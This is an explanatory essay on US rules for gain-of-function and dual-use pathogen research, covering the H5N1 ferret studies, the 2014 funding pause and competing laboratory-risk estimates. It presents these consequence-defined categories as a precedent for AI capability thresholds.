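# Defining dangerous research by its possible consequences: US rules for enhanced pandemic pathogens as a precedent for AI

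## What a consequence-defined category is

Regulators of hazardous research can often judge how bad an accident would be but not how likely it is. For example, an influenza virus that spread easily between people and killed many of them would be a catastrophe outside the laboratory, but it is much harder to establish how often laboratories lose control of such viruses. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gave Congress one reason in *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*: reporting requirements for laboratory incidents vary, some incidents are never recorded outside the institution where they happened, and no single repository collects the rest.

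A consequence-defined category is a class of research or technical systems that officials pick out by how severe the harm could be. It lets them write rules when they don't know how probable an accident or deliberate misuse is, because they apply extra scrutiny to everything in the class without first estimating that probability. Since 2017 the US government has treated some pathogen research this way, beginning with work that experts expect to yield an enhanced pathogen likely to spread widely and cause severe disease. AI developers and lawmakers use a similar device, the capability threshold, which is a described level of ability in an AI model, such as the ability to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. The threshold triggers safeguards once the developer finds that a model has reached that level or cannot rule out that it has.

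The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has replaced the pathogen rules of 2017 and 2024. The comparison with AI is still relevant because the new policy leaves most purely computational biology outside its prohibitions and commits the White House to convening a group of agencies to monitor the overlap between biology and AI.

### Terms from pathogen research

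Transmissibility is how readily a pathogen spreads between hosts, and virulence is how severe a disease it causes. A severe pandemic requires high levels of both. The U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) illustrates this with two natural viruses that officials excluded from the class of pathogens with pandemic potential. Ebola typically kills more than 30% of people known to have caught it, but it spreads mostly through direct contact with the blood or body fluids of people who already have symptoms, and none of its outbreaks since 1976 has become a pandemic. The omicron lineage of the COVID-19 virus spread easily around the world, but by May 2024 it killed fewer than 0.5% of people with a recorded infection, and most people who caught it did not become seriously ill.

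The omicron case also shows that severity depends partly on the hosts. The officials based their judgement on the immunity people had built up by then and on the vaccines and treatments available. They could well have reached a different judgement about the same virus in a population with no immunity.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Taken literally, the term covers a large share of ordinary microbiology, because scientists routinely add and remove functions to find out what genes do. A working group of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, studied the question. Its draft report, *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), concluded that only a small subset of this work carries risks large enough to warrant extra oversight. Much of the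 difficulty in writing the rules is defining that subset without including other gain-of-function work.

Research can harm the public by accident or through misuse. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) distinguishes biosafety, which covers unintentional exposure and release, from biosecurity, which covers theft, diversion and intentional release. Someone could also misuse published results without access to the organism, and physically securing the organism would not prevent this. Dual use research of concern is life sciences research whose results someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat.

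### Splitting risk into three factors

In risk analysis, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. For an experiment that might create a dangerous pathogen it helps to split the likelihood in two:

**expected harm = outcome likelihood × event likelihood × severity**

*Outcome likelihood* is the chance that the work produces the dangerous property. *Event likelihood* is the chance that the property, once it exists, leads to harm through an accident or deliberate misuse. *Severity* is the expected harm if that happens. It is an average, because an escaped virus might die out after a few infections or might spread worldwide.

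The factors are separated because they require different evidence. A virologist can judge outcome likelihood from the experiment's design and earlier work on similar organisms. Epidemiologists can estimate severity to some extent. Event likelihood depends on ventilation, locks, the staff's training, tiredness and honesty, and the intentions of outsiders, all of which are hard to judge from the experiment's design.

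Suppose a project has a 1 in 10 chance of producing a pathogen whose release would kill a million people on average. The expected harm is 0.1 × 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 100 deaths, if the chance of a release is 1 in 1,000, but one death if it is 1 in 100,000. If a regulator cannot tell which chance of release is right, the estimate of expected harm is uncertain by a factor of 100, however well the regulator knows the other two factors.

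Misuse is harder to quantify than accidents because the intentions of a would-be attacker leave much less of a record than equipment failures and human errors do. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific assessed gain-of-function research on influenza viruses and coronaviruses for the US government. Its lead investigator, Casagrande (2016), told the NSABB in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that the firm had assessed the risk of accidents quantitatively but the risk of misuse only "semi-quantitatively". The firm also assessed only the change in risk compared with research on the unmodified viruses, which requires less information than an absolute estimate. If a laboratory is equally likely to accidentally release the modified and the unmodified strain, the unknown accident rate cancels out, leaving a ratio of severities. But this ratio doesn't show whether the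 total risk is large or small.

### What each kind of rule examines

Rules for dangerous research differ in which of the three factors someone must judge before the rule applies.

| Kind of rule | Outcome likelihood | Event likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of agents | No judgement | No judgement | Inferred from the agent's identity |
| Consequence-defined category | Coarse judgement | No judgement at entry | Direct judgement |
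| Risk threshold | Estimate | Estimate | Estimate, or a fixed level of harm |

A list of agents uses an agent's name as a proxy for severity. Federal law requires the US health department to keep a list of "select agents", biological agents and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health, and the agriculture department keeps a similar list for threats to animals and plants. The Congressional Research Service also describes four "risk groups" that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses, which range from organisms that do not cause disease in healthy adults to those likely to cause serious or lethal disease for which treatments are not usually available. Lists are easy to apply because an inspector needs to know only which agents a lab has, and two inspectors will nearly always agree. The proxy fails when an experiment changes the organism, because an unlisted agent may acquire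 the property that would have put it on the list.

A consequence-defined category uses no proxy, so the person applying it has to judge directly what the resulting organism could do and, roughly, whether the work is likely to produce it. Under the 2024 policy, the test of likelihood was whether an outcome was "reasonably anticipated". An outcome meets this test if people with the relevant expertise would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they would think it technically possible and highly unlikely. In the accompanying guidance, the U.S. Government explained that the outcome need not be the most likely one or have a chance above 50%. It gave the example of a pandemic influenza study that would go to review because the virus might become more transmissible, even though experts think it will most probably lose function. The 2026 policy keeps the test almost word for word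 under a different label.

The test sets no numerical threshold, so one scientist may take "non-trivial" to mean one chance in a hundred and another may take it to mean one in five. Excluding very unlikely outcomes also leaves out some expected harm. If event likelihood is equal, a 1 in 10,000 chance of creating a pathogen whose release would kill 100 million people counts as much in the formula as a 1 in 100 chance of creating one that would kill a million. Scientists applying the 2024 test would probably leave out the first project and might well send the second to review. The government excluded very unlikely outcomes because it wanted to give priority to the experiments that may pose the greatest risks, and almost any experiment has some imaginable bad result. Researchers who got such a result unexpectedly had to halt the study and report it. This backstop matters because, as the Congressional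 Research Service points out, experiments can unintentionally raise virulence or transmissibility.

A risk threshold is a limit stated as a probability of a given harm. For example, a hypothetical threshold might permit a project only if it carries less than one chance in a million per year of a release that kills more than a thousand people. To apply it, someone has to estimate how likely the pathogen is to arise, to escape, and to kill that many people if it does escape. The same experiment could therefore pass in an excellent laboratory and fail in a poor one. A consequence-defined category would cover the experiment in both laboratories, because the quality of containment doesn't change what the organism could do once outside. Whether ignoring that difference is a fault depends on how good the risk estimates would be. If they are uncertain by a factor of a hundred or more, the threshold's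 finer distinctions may mostly reflect errors in the estimates, and a researcher who wants approval has a strong incentive to argue for the lower figure.

Actual rules mix these types. The 2024 policy had one category that combined a list of agents with a set of experimental outcomes, and another, for pandemic risks, that did not depend on a list. The term "risk-based" can also be misleading when applied to a policy centred on consequences, because consequences are only part of risk in the formula above. The new policy uses the term itself, and Galen Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, described the policy as "a risk-based approach centered on the potential consequences of research".

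### The trigger and the decision

Rules of this kind take probability into account, although people sometimes say they ignore it. Experts judge outcome likelihood when they decide whether a project enters the category. Under the 2017 and 2024 rules, reviewers also considered event likelihood after a project had entered. A *trigger* is the condition that starts a review or a set of safeguards. A severe possible outcome was enough to meet that condition, but it did not settle what the reviewers then decided about the project.

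The NSABB Working Group proposed two attributes that would mark research as being of concern, high transmissibility and high virulence in the resulting pathogen, and a separate set of principles for deciding whether to fund it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) adopted the same structure in its *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017), and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) turned it into a working procedure in its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017).

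Under the HHS procedure, a funding agency such as NIH first checked a proposal for scientific merit. If the agency was considering funding it and reasonably anticipated that the work would create, transfer or use a pathogen in the category, it had to refer the proposal to the department. The laboratory's safety record did not affect whether a proposal was referred. A group with expertise ranging from biosafety to law and ethics then assessed the proposal against eight criteria, several of which did consider the likelihood of a harmful event. The investigator and the institution had to show the capacity and commitment to do the work safely and securely, and to respond rapidly to accidents, lapses in procedure and security breaches. The reviewers also had to find that the potential benefits justified the risks and that no equally effective but safer method could answer the same question.

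The group could recommend funding, refusal, or funding on condition that the researchers changed certain experiments or took further precautions. It was to recommend against funding any project that failed any of the eight criteria. So a proposal could trigger review and still go ahead, and two proposals for the same pathogen could get different recommendations because one laboratory was better run.

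Event likelihood returned in the review, but none of the eight criteria required the reviewers to put a number on the chance of an escape. They had to judge people, buildings and procedures instead, which is perhaps more manageable than estimating a probability. The Congressional Research Service reports that some researchers doubt that a risk-benefit assessment can reliably show whether the risks of this research outweigh its benefits, because there is little data and the result depends heavily on the assessor's tolerance for risk. Others reply that assessors in many fields routinely work with incomplete data. Considering event likelihood in the review rather than in the trigger does not fix the lack of data, but it lets the government single out a project for scrutiny before anyone has settled the argument about accident rates.

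The separation holds only where meeting the definition leads to a review. The 2026 policy bans some research from federal funding solely because it meets the definition, which does not include how well a laboratory could contain the result.

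## 2004 to 2014: from lists of agents to properties of pathogens

By 2004 US law controlled who could possess the most dangerous microbes. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 required laboratories to register the select agents they held and keep them physically secure, and barred certain people from possessing them. These controls depended on the name of the organism. No official body was responsible for weighing a proposed experiment's benefits against the chance that someone would misuse the results.

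*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (National Academies, 2004), usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair, Gerald Fink, drew attention to this gap. It pointed out that someone could steal a dangerous agent from a laboratory, but could also use research results to create a new one. Registration and locks address only the risk of theft.

### Seven classes of experiments

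The committee proposed that scientists submit seven classes of experiment for review: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent, make it more transmissible, change which hosts it can infect, help it evade detection, or enable someone to turn it into a weapon. The classes covered diseases of people, animals and plants. They also covered experiments that would make a harmless microbe virulent, although no list of dangerous agents would include that microbe.

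The committee chose experiments that were feasible with existing knowledge or foreseeable advances, and tried to leave out improbable scenarios. It therefore judged roughly whether the experiments could work, but it did not estimate how likely an attack was.

An experiment in any of the seven classes would require review, but the National Academies' committee expected much of this work to continue. It preferred improving communication between scientists and government to looking for areas of research to prohibit. Researchers would declare the experiment on a form they already sent to their institutional biosafety committee, a local panel that reviews genetic engineering work. About 400 of these panels had registered with NIH. A panel could clear the project or refer it to an NIH advisory committee and possibly to the NIH director.

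The committee accepted broad categories as a reason to examine an experiment, but not as a reason to keep its results secret. It wanted journals to review papers voluntarily and opposed a new class of "sensitive but unclassified" biology. It argued that such categories would inevitably be vague, and that scaring scientists away from biodefence research was at that time a greater risk than accidentally publishing something dangerous.

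The report also recommended a national advisory board, which the government set up as the NSABB. In 2007 the board defined dual use research of concern (DURC) as research that experts can reasonably expect to yield something that others could directly misuse against public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) repeats this definition.

This definition names no organisms, so it can cover a pathogen that nobody has made yet. But it is hard to apply because it doesn't state how large the threat must be. In *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern*, Berns, Casadevall and colleagues (2012), all members of the board, acknowledged that attempts to describe such research had lacked specificity and concrete examples until the avian flu case they were writing about.

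### The dispute over H5N1 influenza

H5N1 is a bird influenza virus that rarely infects people. It was highly virulent in people, having killed 59% of those with confirmed infections by early 2012. But it very rarely spread from one person to another, so it was not transmissible enough to cause a pandemic.

In 2011 two NIH-funded research groups, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, reported altered H5N1 viruses that spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets are the animals researchers most often use to study how influenza might spread between people. Until then scientists had not known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. The finding gave governments a reason to prepare for a natural H5N1 pandemic, but the papers also described how to make the altered viruses.

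The groups had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked the NSABB whether the journals should publish them. The board unanimously advised publishing the main results without the methods and details that would let others repeat the work. Berns and colleagues called this an unprecedented recommendation for the life sciences.

Their explanation relied heavily on how severe the harm could be. They wrote that assessing the risk of misuse requires considering the intentions and capabilities of people who want to do harm and the public's preparedness, but they published no probability for any of this. They feared a pandemic deadlier than the 1918 influenza and concluded that the potential harm of full publication exceeded the benefits. The board gave the same advice on Kawaoka's paper, although the virus it described was not highly pathogenic, as the BBC's *Bird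 flu 'censorship' decision* noted. The board apparently found the virus's ability to spread between mammals worrying enough.

The board reversed its advice at the end of March 2012. By then the World Health Organization had held a meeting at which the two scientists presented unpublished data, and both had revised their papers. The board also heard new epidemiological evidence and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

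The majority had three main reasons. They thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly virulent and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New field evidence suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials monitor natural viruses. They also worried that other countries would cooperate less on pandemic preparedness if the United States seemed to be withholding useful information. In his *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the board.

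The six dissenters disagreed with the majority about what Fouchier's virus could do. They thought that it spread through the air and appeared to be as virulent as the strain it came from. They also doubted that surveillance systems could make much use of the data soon. Some of this disagreement was about values, such as how much possible benefit justifies a given danger. But the members also disagreed about whether an existing virus was both airborne and virulent, even after they had read the data and questioned the scientists who made the virus. Reviewers who have to predict those properties from a research proposal have less evidence, so rules based on anticipated outcomes will probably produce similar disagreements, even among experts.

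The NSABB also objected that its own review came too late. It wanted institutions to identify dual use problems early in a project, not when a manuscript was ready for publication. By then the organism exists, and the researchers may already have described their results to colleagues.

### The research moratorium and the question of accidents

In January 2012 influenza researchers from several countries, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to a 60-day pause in experiments that would make H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals. Fouchier acknowledged that the organisers were concerned about a government move to stop the research, according to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, a news report by the infectious disease centre CIDRAP. In *Transmission studies resume for avian flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) wrote that the pause, which lasted a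 year, was meant to give them time to describe the work's benefits and safety measures and to let governments review their policies. By January 2013 they considered those aims met in some countries and nearly met in others. Collins and Fauci announced for NIH that researchers with US funding had agreed to wait until HHS finished new rules for this work.

Earlier arguments over dual-use research had mostly concerned deliberate misuse, but critics of the ferret studies also asked what would happen if the viruses escaped. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, describes this as a shift from debate about "dual-use research" to debate about "gain-of-function research". Some critics wanted laboratories to do such work only at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment, instead of the enhanced level 3 that Fouchier's group had used. Others replied that the group's extra precautions,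 which included vaccinating staff against H5N1, made the work about as safe as it would be at level 4.

The NSABB found that both groups had worked under rigorous safety conditions, but added that viruses with greatly altered properties might need different safety requirements. The right level of containment for an altered virus therefore depends partly on what it can do, which may not be clear from its name.

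### The 2012 policy: a list and seven effects

Federal officials issued their first general rules for DURC in the same week that the board reversed itself. *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) applied to research that federal agencies funded or conducted, and contained a two-part test.

One part required the project to involve at least one of 15 agents and toxins, which included highly pathogenic avian influenza, Ebola virus, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, and the viruses that cause smallpox. All 15 were already select agents, and officials had chosen them as posing the greatest risk of deliberate misuse with the potential for mass casualties or other devastating effects.

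The other part concerned the outcome. Researchers had to aim for, produce or reasonably anticipate at least one of seven effects:

1. The agent or toxin becomes more harmful.
2. Immunity or a vaccine becomes less effective, without a clinical or agricultural justification.
3. The agent or toxin resists useful preventive measures or treatments, or evades detection.
4. It becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread deliberately.
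5. It can infect different hosts or tissues.
6. A host population becomes more susceptible to it.
7. The work creates or restores an eradicated or extinct agent on the list.

Most of these effects closely resemble the seven classes in the Fink report, although the committee had not restricted its classes to a list of agents. In 2026 officials would use a similar set of seven outcomes to define research that may not receive federal funds, but in 2012 the effects led only to a review. If a project met both parts of the test, the funding agency first decided whether it also fit the definition of DURC, which officials had by then narrowed to research that could pose a "significant threat with broad potential consequences". The agency then weighed the risks and benefits and worked out a plan with the institution to reduce the risks. The plan might change the experiment, add safety measures or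 settle how the researchers would communicate their results. If that was not enough, the agency could ask the researchers to remove details from a publication, or it could classify the work or withdraw the money.

An experiment had to meet both parts of the test, so the policy missed dangerous experiments on organisms outside the list. For example, an experiment that would probably make the virus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) spread more easily between mammals would have the fourth effect, but it would not require a review because the MERS virus was not one of the 15 agents. The same experiment on highly pathogenic H5N1 would meet both parts. The select agent rules would not have filled the gap, because the MERS virus was not yet a select agent at the time of the symposium summarised in the National Research Council's *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function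 Research* (2015). Officials could have added the MERS virus to the list, but they would have had the same problem with the next virus they had not anticipated.

The list did make the policy quick to apply. Agencies had 60 days to count their projects on the 15 agents and report how many of those might have one of the seven effects. Without the list, their staff would have had to consider the possible outcomes of every microbiology project they funded.

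In September 2014 the government extended the system to universities and other research institutions, which had to identify DURC in their own laboratories and carry out measures to reduce the risks. HHS's reason was that institutions know their own research best. Institutions had until 24 September 2015 to comply, according to the University of North Texas' *Regulatory Background*. The University of Wisconsin had already set up a committee after the 2012 policy to check grants, experiments and manuscripts for DURC. Reviewers examined Kawaoka's influenza protocol more than 40 times between 2006 and the National Research Council's symposium.

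### Funding rules for one virus

The 2012 policy covered seven effects in 15 agents, but HHS wrote stricter rules for one kind of experiment on one virus. At the end of 2012 it proposed a framework for deciding whether to fund gain-of-function research on highly pathogenic H5N1. In the slides *Proposed Framework on HPAI H5N1 GOF Research*, Patterson, an NIH official, asked whether the department should refuse to fund all such research, and whether it should fund work that scientists could not openly publish. According to Scientific American's *What Science Should We Fund?*, the proposal required a study to address a question of high significance to public health. A study likely to make the virus more transmissible, more virulent or able to infect a wider range of hosts needed further evidence in its favour.

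Many researchers at an international conference in December 2012 thought this covered too much useful work, as Government Executive (2013) reported. Kawaoka suggested limiting the rules to attempts to make the virus more transmissible through the air. NIH leaders then described a similar scope, covering research that might increase the spread of H5N1 between mammals by respiratory droplets. HHS published the final framework in February 2013, with seven criteria that a proposal had to meet, according to BioCentury's *U.S. releases stricter rules on dangerous pathogens research*.

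At a briefing covered in CIDRAP's *Feds unveil new policies for 'dual-use' H5N1 research*, Patterson said the two ferret studies would probably have met the criteria if the framework had existed when the groups applied for funding. She expected they would have received more consideration beforehand. If she was right, the new rules would have made the argument about the studies happen earlier but would not have prevented the studies. For a critic who thought nobody should make these viruses, this was a small improvement. The rules did resolve the NSABB's complaint about timing, but only for H5N1.

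### The 2014 laboratory incidents and the funding pause

In 2014 several federal laboratories had safety failures involving anthrax, smallpox and H5N1. Staff shipped pathogens that they had not fully inactivated, and someone found live smallpox virus in an NIH storage area. A biosafety specialist at the National Research Council's symposium said that none of the US incidents had infected a laboratory worker. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suspended activities and reviewed its procedures, NIH inventoried all its laboratories, and in August the White House urged federal agencies to search their facilities for unregistered agents.

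On 17 October 2014 the U.S. government (2014) stopped new funding for a set of gain-of-function experiments. In answers to common questions a month later, the U.S. government (2014) explained that the laboratory incidents had led it to reassess the risks and benefits. The Congressional Research Service describes the incidents as unrelated to the H5N1 studies. They were evidence about event likelihood, since they showed that well-funded government laboratories make mistakes with dangerous organisms. But officials paused experiments whose products could cause a pandemic if a similar mistake happened, rather than research on anthrax or smallpox or research at laboratories with poor safety records.

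The pause covered projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make certain viruses more virulent or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route. These were influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause MERS and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). Officials chose them because they can cause serious illness and spread easily enough that way to start a pandemic. The pause included every influenza virus, not only the highly pathogenic strains on the 2012 list. The starting strain could be mild, because the pause depended on how the experiment would change it.

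Tests on natural viruses could continue unless the tests were likely to increase one of these properties. The pause also did not cover computer modelling or work on isolated genes, because neither produces an infectious virus. An agency head could grant an exception for research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

The scope of the pause now depended mainly on anticipated properties, but officials still named the viruses. At the symposium David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who had co-written the NSABB members' 2012 explanation, argued that the discussion should be about properties and not about experimental methods. He was most concerned about pathogens that combine high virulence with high transmissibility, perhaps with resistance to existing treatments, and was not concerned about deliberately enhancing only one of these properties. By that standard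 the pause was too broad, because it covered experiments expected to increase either virulence or transmissibility. It was also too narrow, because it did not include Ebola, and Relman mentioned creating an Ebola virus that spreads by the respiratory route as an example of research that might be too risky to do at all.

Applying the definition took a lot of judgement. NIH initially identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause and, according to the Congressional Research Service, sent letters to 14 institutions. It asked the lead scientists to assess whether the pause applied to their work, then discussed individual experiments with them. These scientists knew the experiments best but stood to lose their funding. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that many researchers were unsure how to proceed. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called the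 pause "really excellent news".

Officials had less discretion over existing grants than over new money. They stopped affected work under contracts, but could only ask researchers with current grants to pause voluntarily. During the pause, the NSABB was to draft recommendations with the help of a commissioned study of the risks and benefits. The government would then write a permanent policy, and it expected the whole process to take less than a year. HHS lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, according to the CDC's *Dual Use Research of Concern and Bird Flu*, more than three years after it began.

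## 2014 to 2016: attempts to estimate the probability of a laboratory-caused pandemic

The US government paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments in October 2014 to weigh their risks and benefits. Two months later, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) gave a rough estimate of the risk. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had welcomed the pause, and Thomas Inglesby of the UPMC Center for Health Security asked others to challenge the estimate. They thought qualitative arguments had failed to resolve the dispute, and they wanted a quantitative risk assessment before anyone approved an experiment that could start a pandemic.

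### An estimate from past laboratory infections

Lipsitch and Inglesby's example was work on influenza viruses that scientists alter to spread easily between mammals. They assumed that the altered virus could spread between people, so their calculation leaves out outcome likelihood and covers only event likelihood and severity. It multiplies four numbers:

**expected deaths = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads worldwide × number of people infected × share of them who die**

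They estimated the chance of an infection from reports to the CDC about laboratories that handled select agents between 2004 and 2010. Workers in biosafety level 3 laboratories caught 4 infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year), a rate of at least 0.2% per laboratory-year. With only 4 cases, the true rate could be a quarter of this or two and a half times as high. They also used records from the level 3 laboratories of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH. Staff there had 3 accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003, or about 1% per full-time worker per year.

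A simulation put the chance of worldwide spread at 10% to 20%, and simpler models put it at 5% to 60%. Combining the wider range with the CDC data gives a chance of causing a pandemic of between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 800 per laboratory-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population, as past influenza pandemics did, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The upper death rate is close to that of confirmed H5N1 infections, and the lower one represents a greatly weakened version of the virus. With a population of 7 billion, deaths would range from 17 million (7 billion × 0.24 × 0.01) to 1.6 billion (7 billion × 0.38 × 0.6). The published range is 2 million to 1.4 billion. The 2 million is probably a mistake, because the article's final result fits 17 million much better.

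Multiplying all four factors gives about 1,700 to 1.9 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby published a range of 2,000 to 1.4 million. Using the NIAID data, they estimated 10,000 to more than 10 million per full-time worker-year. These averages include years without a pandemic, which would be more than 99.8% of laboratory-years even at the highest CDC-based estimate.

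The top of the recomputed range is about 1,100 times the bottom. The death rate contributes a factor of 60, the chance of spread a factor of 12, and the share of people infected a factor of 1.6. So most of the uncertainty the two scientists acknowledged was about severity.

They also listed reasons why the estimate might be too high or too low. It could be too high because most of these experiments take place in laboratories with extra precautions, or because a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. It could be too low because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at levels 2 and 4, while the 4 infections come only from level 3, or because other countries might have weaker safety standards than the United States.

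### Fouchier's counter-estimate

Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the two ferret studies, started from the same CDC records and estimated a chance tens of millions of times lower. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, published in January 2015, he objected that historical averages ignore the precautions at laboratories such as his at Erasmus Medical Center. His staff handled the viruses inside airtight cabinets and worked in pairs when animals were involved. They were vaccinated against H5N1, and after any incident they would take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine.

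None of the infections in the CDC records involved a virus, so Fouchier started from a rate below 1 in 70,000 per person per year. He divided this by 10 to account for the laboratory's equipment, training and procedures, then by about 3 because influenza vaccines are roughly 65% effective, and by 5 because prompt antiviral treatment is roughly 80% effective. This gave a rate below 1 in 10 million per person per year. Ten people had access to the laboratory, so he expected less than one infection in a million years.

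Fouchier began his estimate of the chance that an infection would spread with the same 5% to 60%. He divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker should release less virus, and by another 100 because a worker in quarantine would meet at most one person instead of about 100. He divided it by 2 because a virus adapted to ferrets probably spreads less well between people. At most 3 infections in 100,000 would then spread. Combining the two parts, Fouchier expected an infection to spread beyond the worker far less than once in 33 billion years, and called the risk negligible.

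Fouchier's estimate of the infection rate per laboratory-year is about 2,000 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's earlier estimate, and his estimate of the chance of spread is 20,000 times lower. Multiplied together, these differences make his estimate of the probability of a pandemic about 40 million times lower. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) disputed every step of his calculation in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

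| Fouchier's step | Lowers the estimate by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only viral infections, of which there were none | 4 | The laboratory-years include work on bacteria, and zero cases would still fit a rate three times as high |
| Counting by person, with 10 people in the laboratory | 3.4 | People with access spend very different amounts of time inside |
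| Equipment, training and procedures | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination | 2.9 | Many workers in the historical data already had vaccinations |
| Antiviral drugs | 5 | Many workers in the historical data already had prompt treatment |
| Less virus from a vaccinated and treated worker | 100 | The true factor is probably 5 to 8, and only if someone notices the infection |
| Quarantine | 100 | No data support the number, and someone must notice the exposure |
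| Weaker spread between people | 2 | The purpose of the ferret studies was to learn about spread between people |

Three round numbers, the 10 for equipment and procedures and the two factors of 100, together contribute a factor of 100,000 to the 40 million. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody knew exactly how effective each safety measure was, but he considered his choices conservative. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that large guesses that make the work look safer are the opposite of conservative when an accident could do so much harm.

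Multiplying the factors also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which is doubtful. Antiviral drugs and quarantine both require someone to notice the exposure. If 1 infection in 100 goes unnoticed, neither measure can stop that infection from spreading, so together they could reduce the average risk by a factor of about 100 at most, not the 10,000 that Fouchier's two factors give. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a review which found that investigators could not identify a direct cause for most laboratory infections, so unnoticed exposures may well be common.

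They also pointed to three recent incidents at CDC laboratories. In each, staff had moved dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless or did not know what it contained. The high-containment laboratory's cabinets, vaccinations and training cannot protect workers in the laboratory that receives the material. Fouchier later replied that none of these incidents had infected anyone.

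The two sides also disagreed about how deadly such a virus would be. Fouchier thought the true death rate of H5N1 was far below 60% because doctors miss mild cases, and he noted that no ferrets had died after catching his virus through the air. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that only six ferrets had caught it this way. Zero deaths among six ferrets is consistent with a death rate as high as 46%.

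Doubts about whether the ferret results apply to people reduce the estimated risk of the experiments, but they also weaken the case for doing them. Supporters said that the mutations found in ferret experiments would help health officials recognise dangerous natural viruses. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered a case in which only a quarter of the viruses from such experiments were dangerous to people. The risk would then be a quarter of their original estimate, a level they still considered exceptionally high, and three out of four warnings based on the experiments would be false alarms.

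In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time* (2015), Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepted Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument and combined it with a 10% chance of worldwide spread and 140 million deaths in a pandemic. For 30 laboratories working for 10 years, this gives a 3 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic and about 4,200 expected deaths. Klotz considered that expected death toll far too high and wanted the work paused indefinitely until it moved to a few laboratories with extraordinary precautions.

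Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, objected that little more than a handful of laboratories did this work and that Klotz had given no reason for rejecting Fouchier's much lower estimate of the chance of spread. But he conceded to Lipsitch and Inglesby that the factor of 10 was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the bird influenza viruses, and that biosafety measures could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus.

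### The Gryphon assessment

Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked for a risk assessment by people with no personal stake in the result. NIH commissioned one from Gryphon Scientific, following the design advice in NSABB's *Framework for Risk and Benefit Assessments of GOF Research* (2015). Casagrande, the firm's lead investigator, presented the results to NSABB in January 2016.

Gryphon's model of accidents had three linked parts. The first used fault trees, which map the combinations of human errors and equipment breakdowns that can cause a failure, to estimate how often infections would occur outside containment. The second simulated chains of infection to estimate the chance that an outbreak would escape local control. The third, a larger epidemic model, estimated illnesses and deaths worldwide. Where an input was uncertain, Gryphon ran the calculation repeatedly with different values from a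 range.

Some of those ranges came from interviews with the scientists who did the experiments, because nobody else knew how often they carried out particular tasks. Gryphon was independent, but it had to rely partly on people with an interest in the outcome.

The firm compared altered viruses with natural ones. Only faster growth in culture had much effect on the chance that a worker would become infected, and the analysts thought it had little scientific use beyond a certain point. Other alterations mattered mainly for what would happen after an infection. For example, natural bird influenza viruses do not spread well enough between people to cause a pandemic, so making them more transmissible would greatly increase the risk, but making them only more virulent would not.

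The worst case was an influenza virus that spreads as easily as a pandemic strain and kills at least 5% of the people who become ill. Casagrande reported that it would pose a greater pandemic risk than any natural strain identified so far. Every other combination of traits that Gryphon examined would pose less risk than the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. NSABB drew on these results when it recommended extra review for work expected to produce pathogens that are both highly transmissible and highly virulent.

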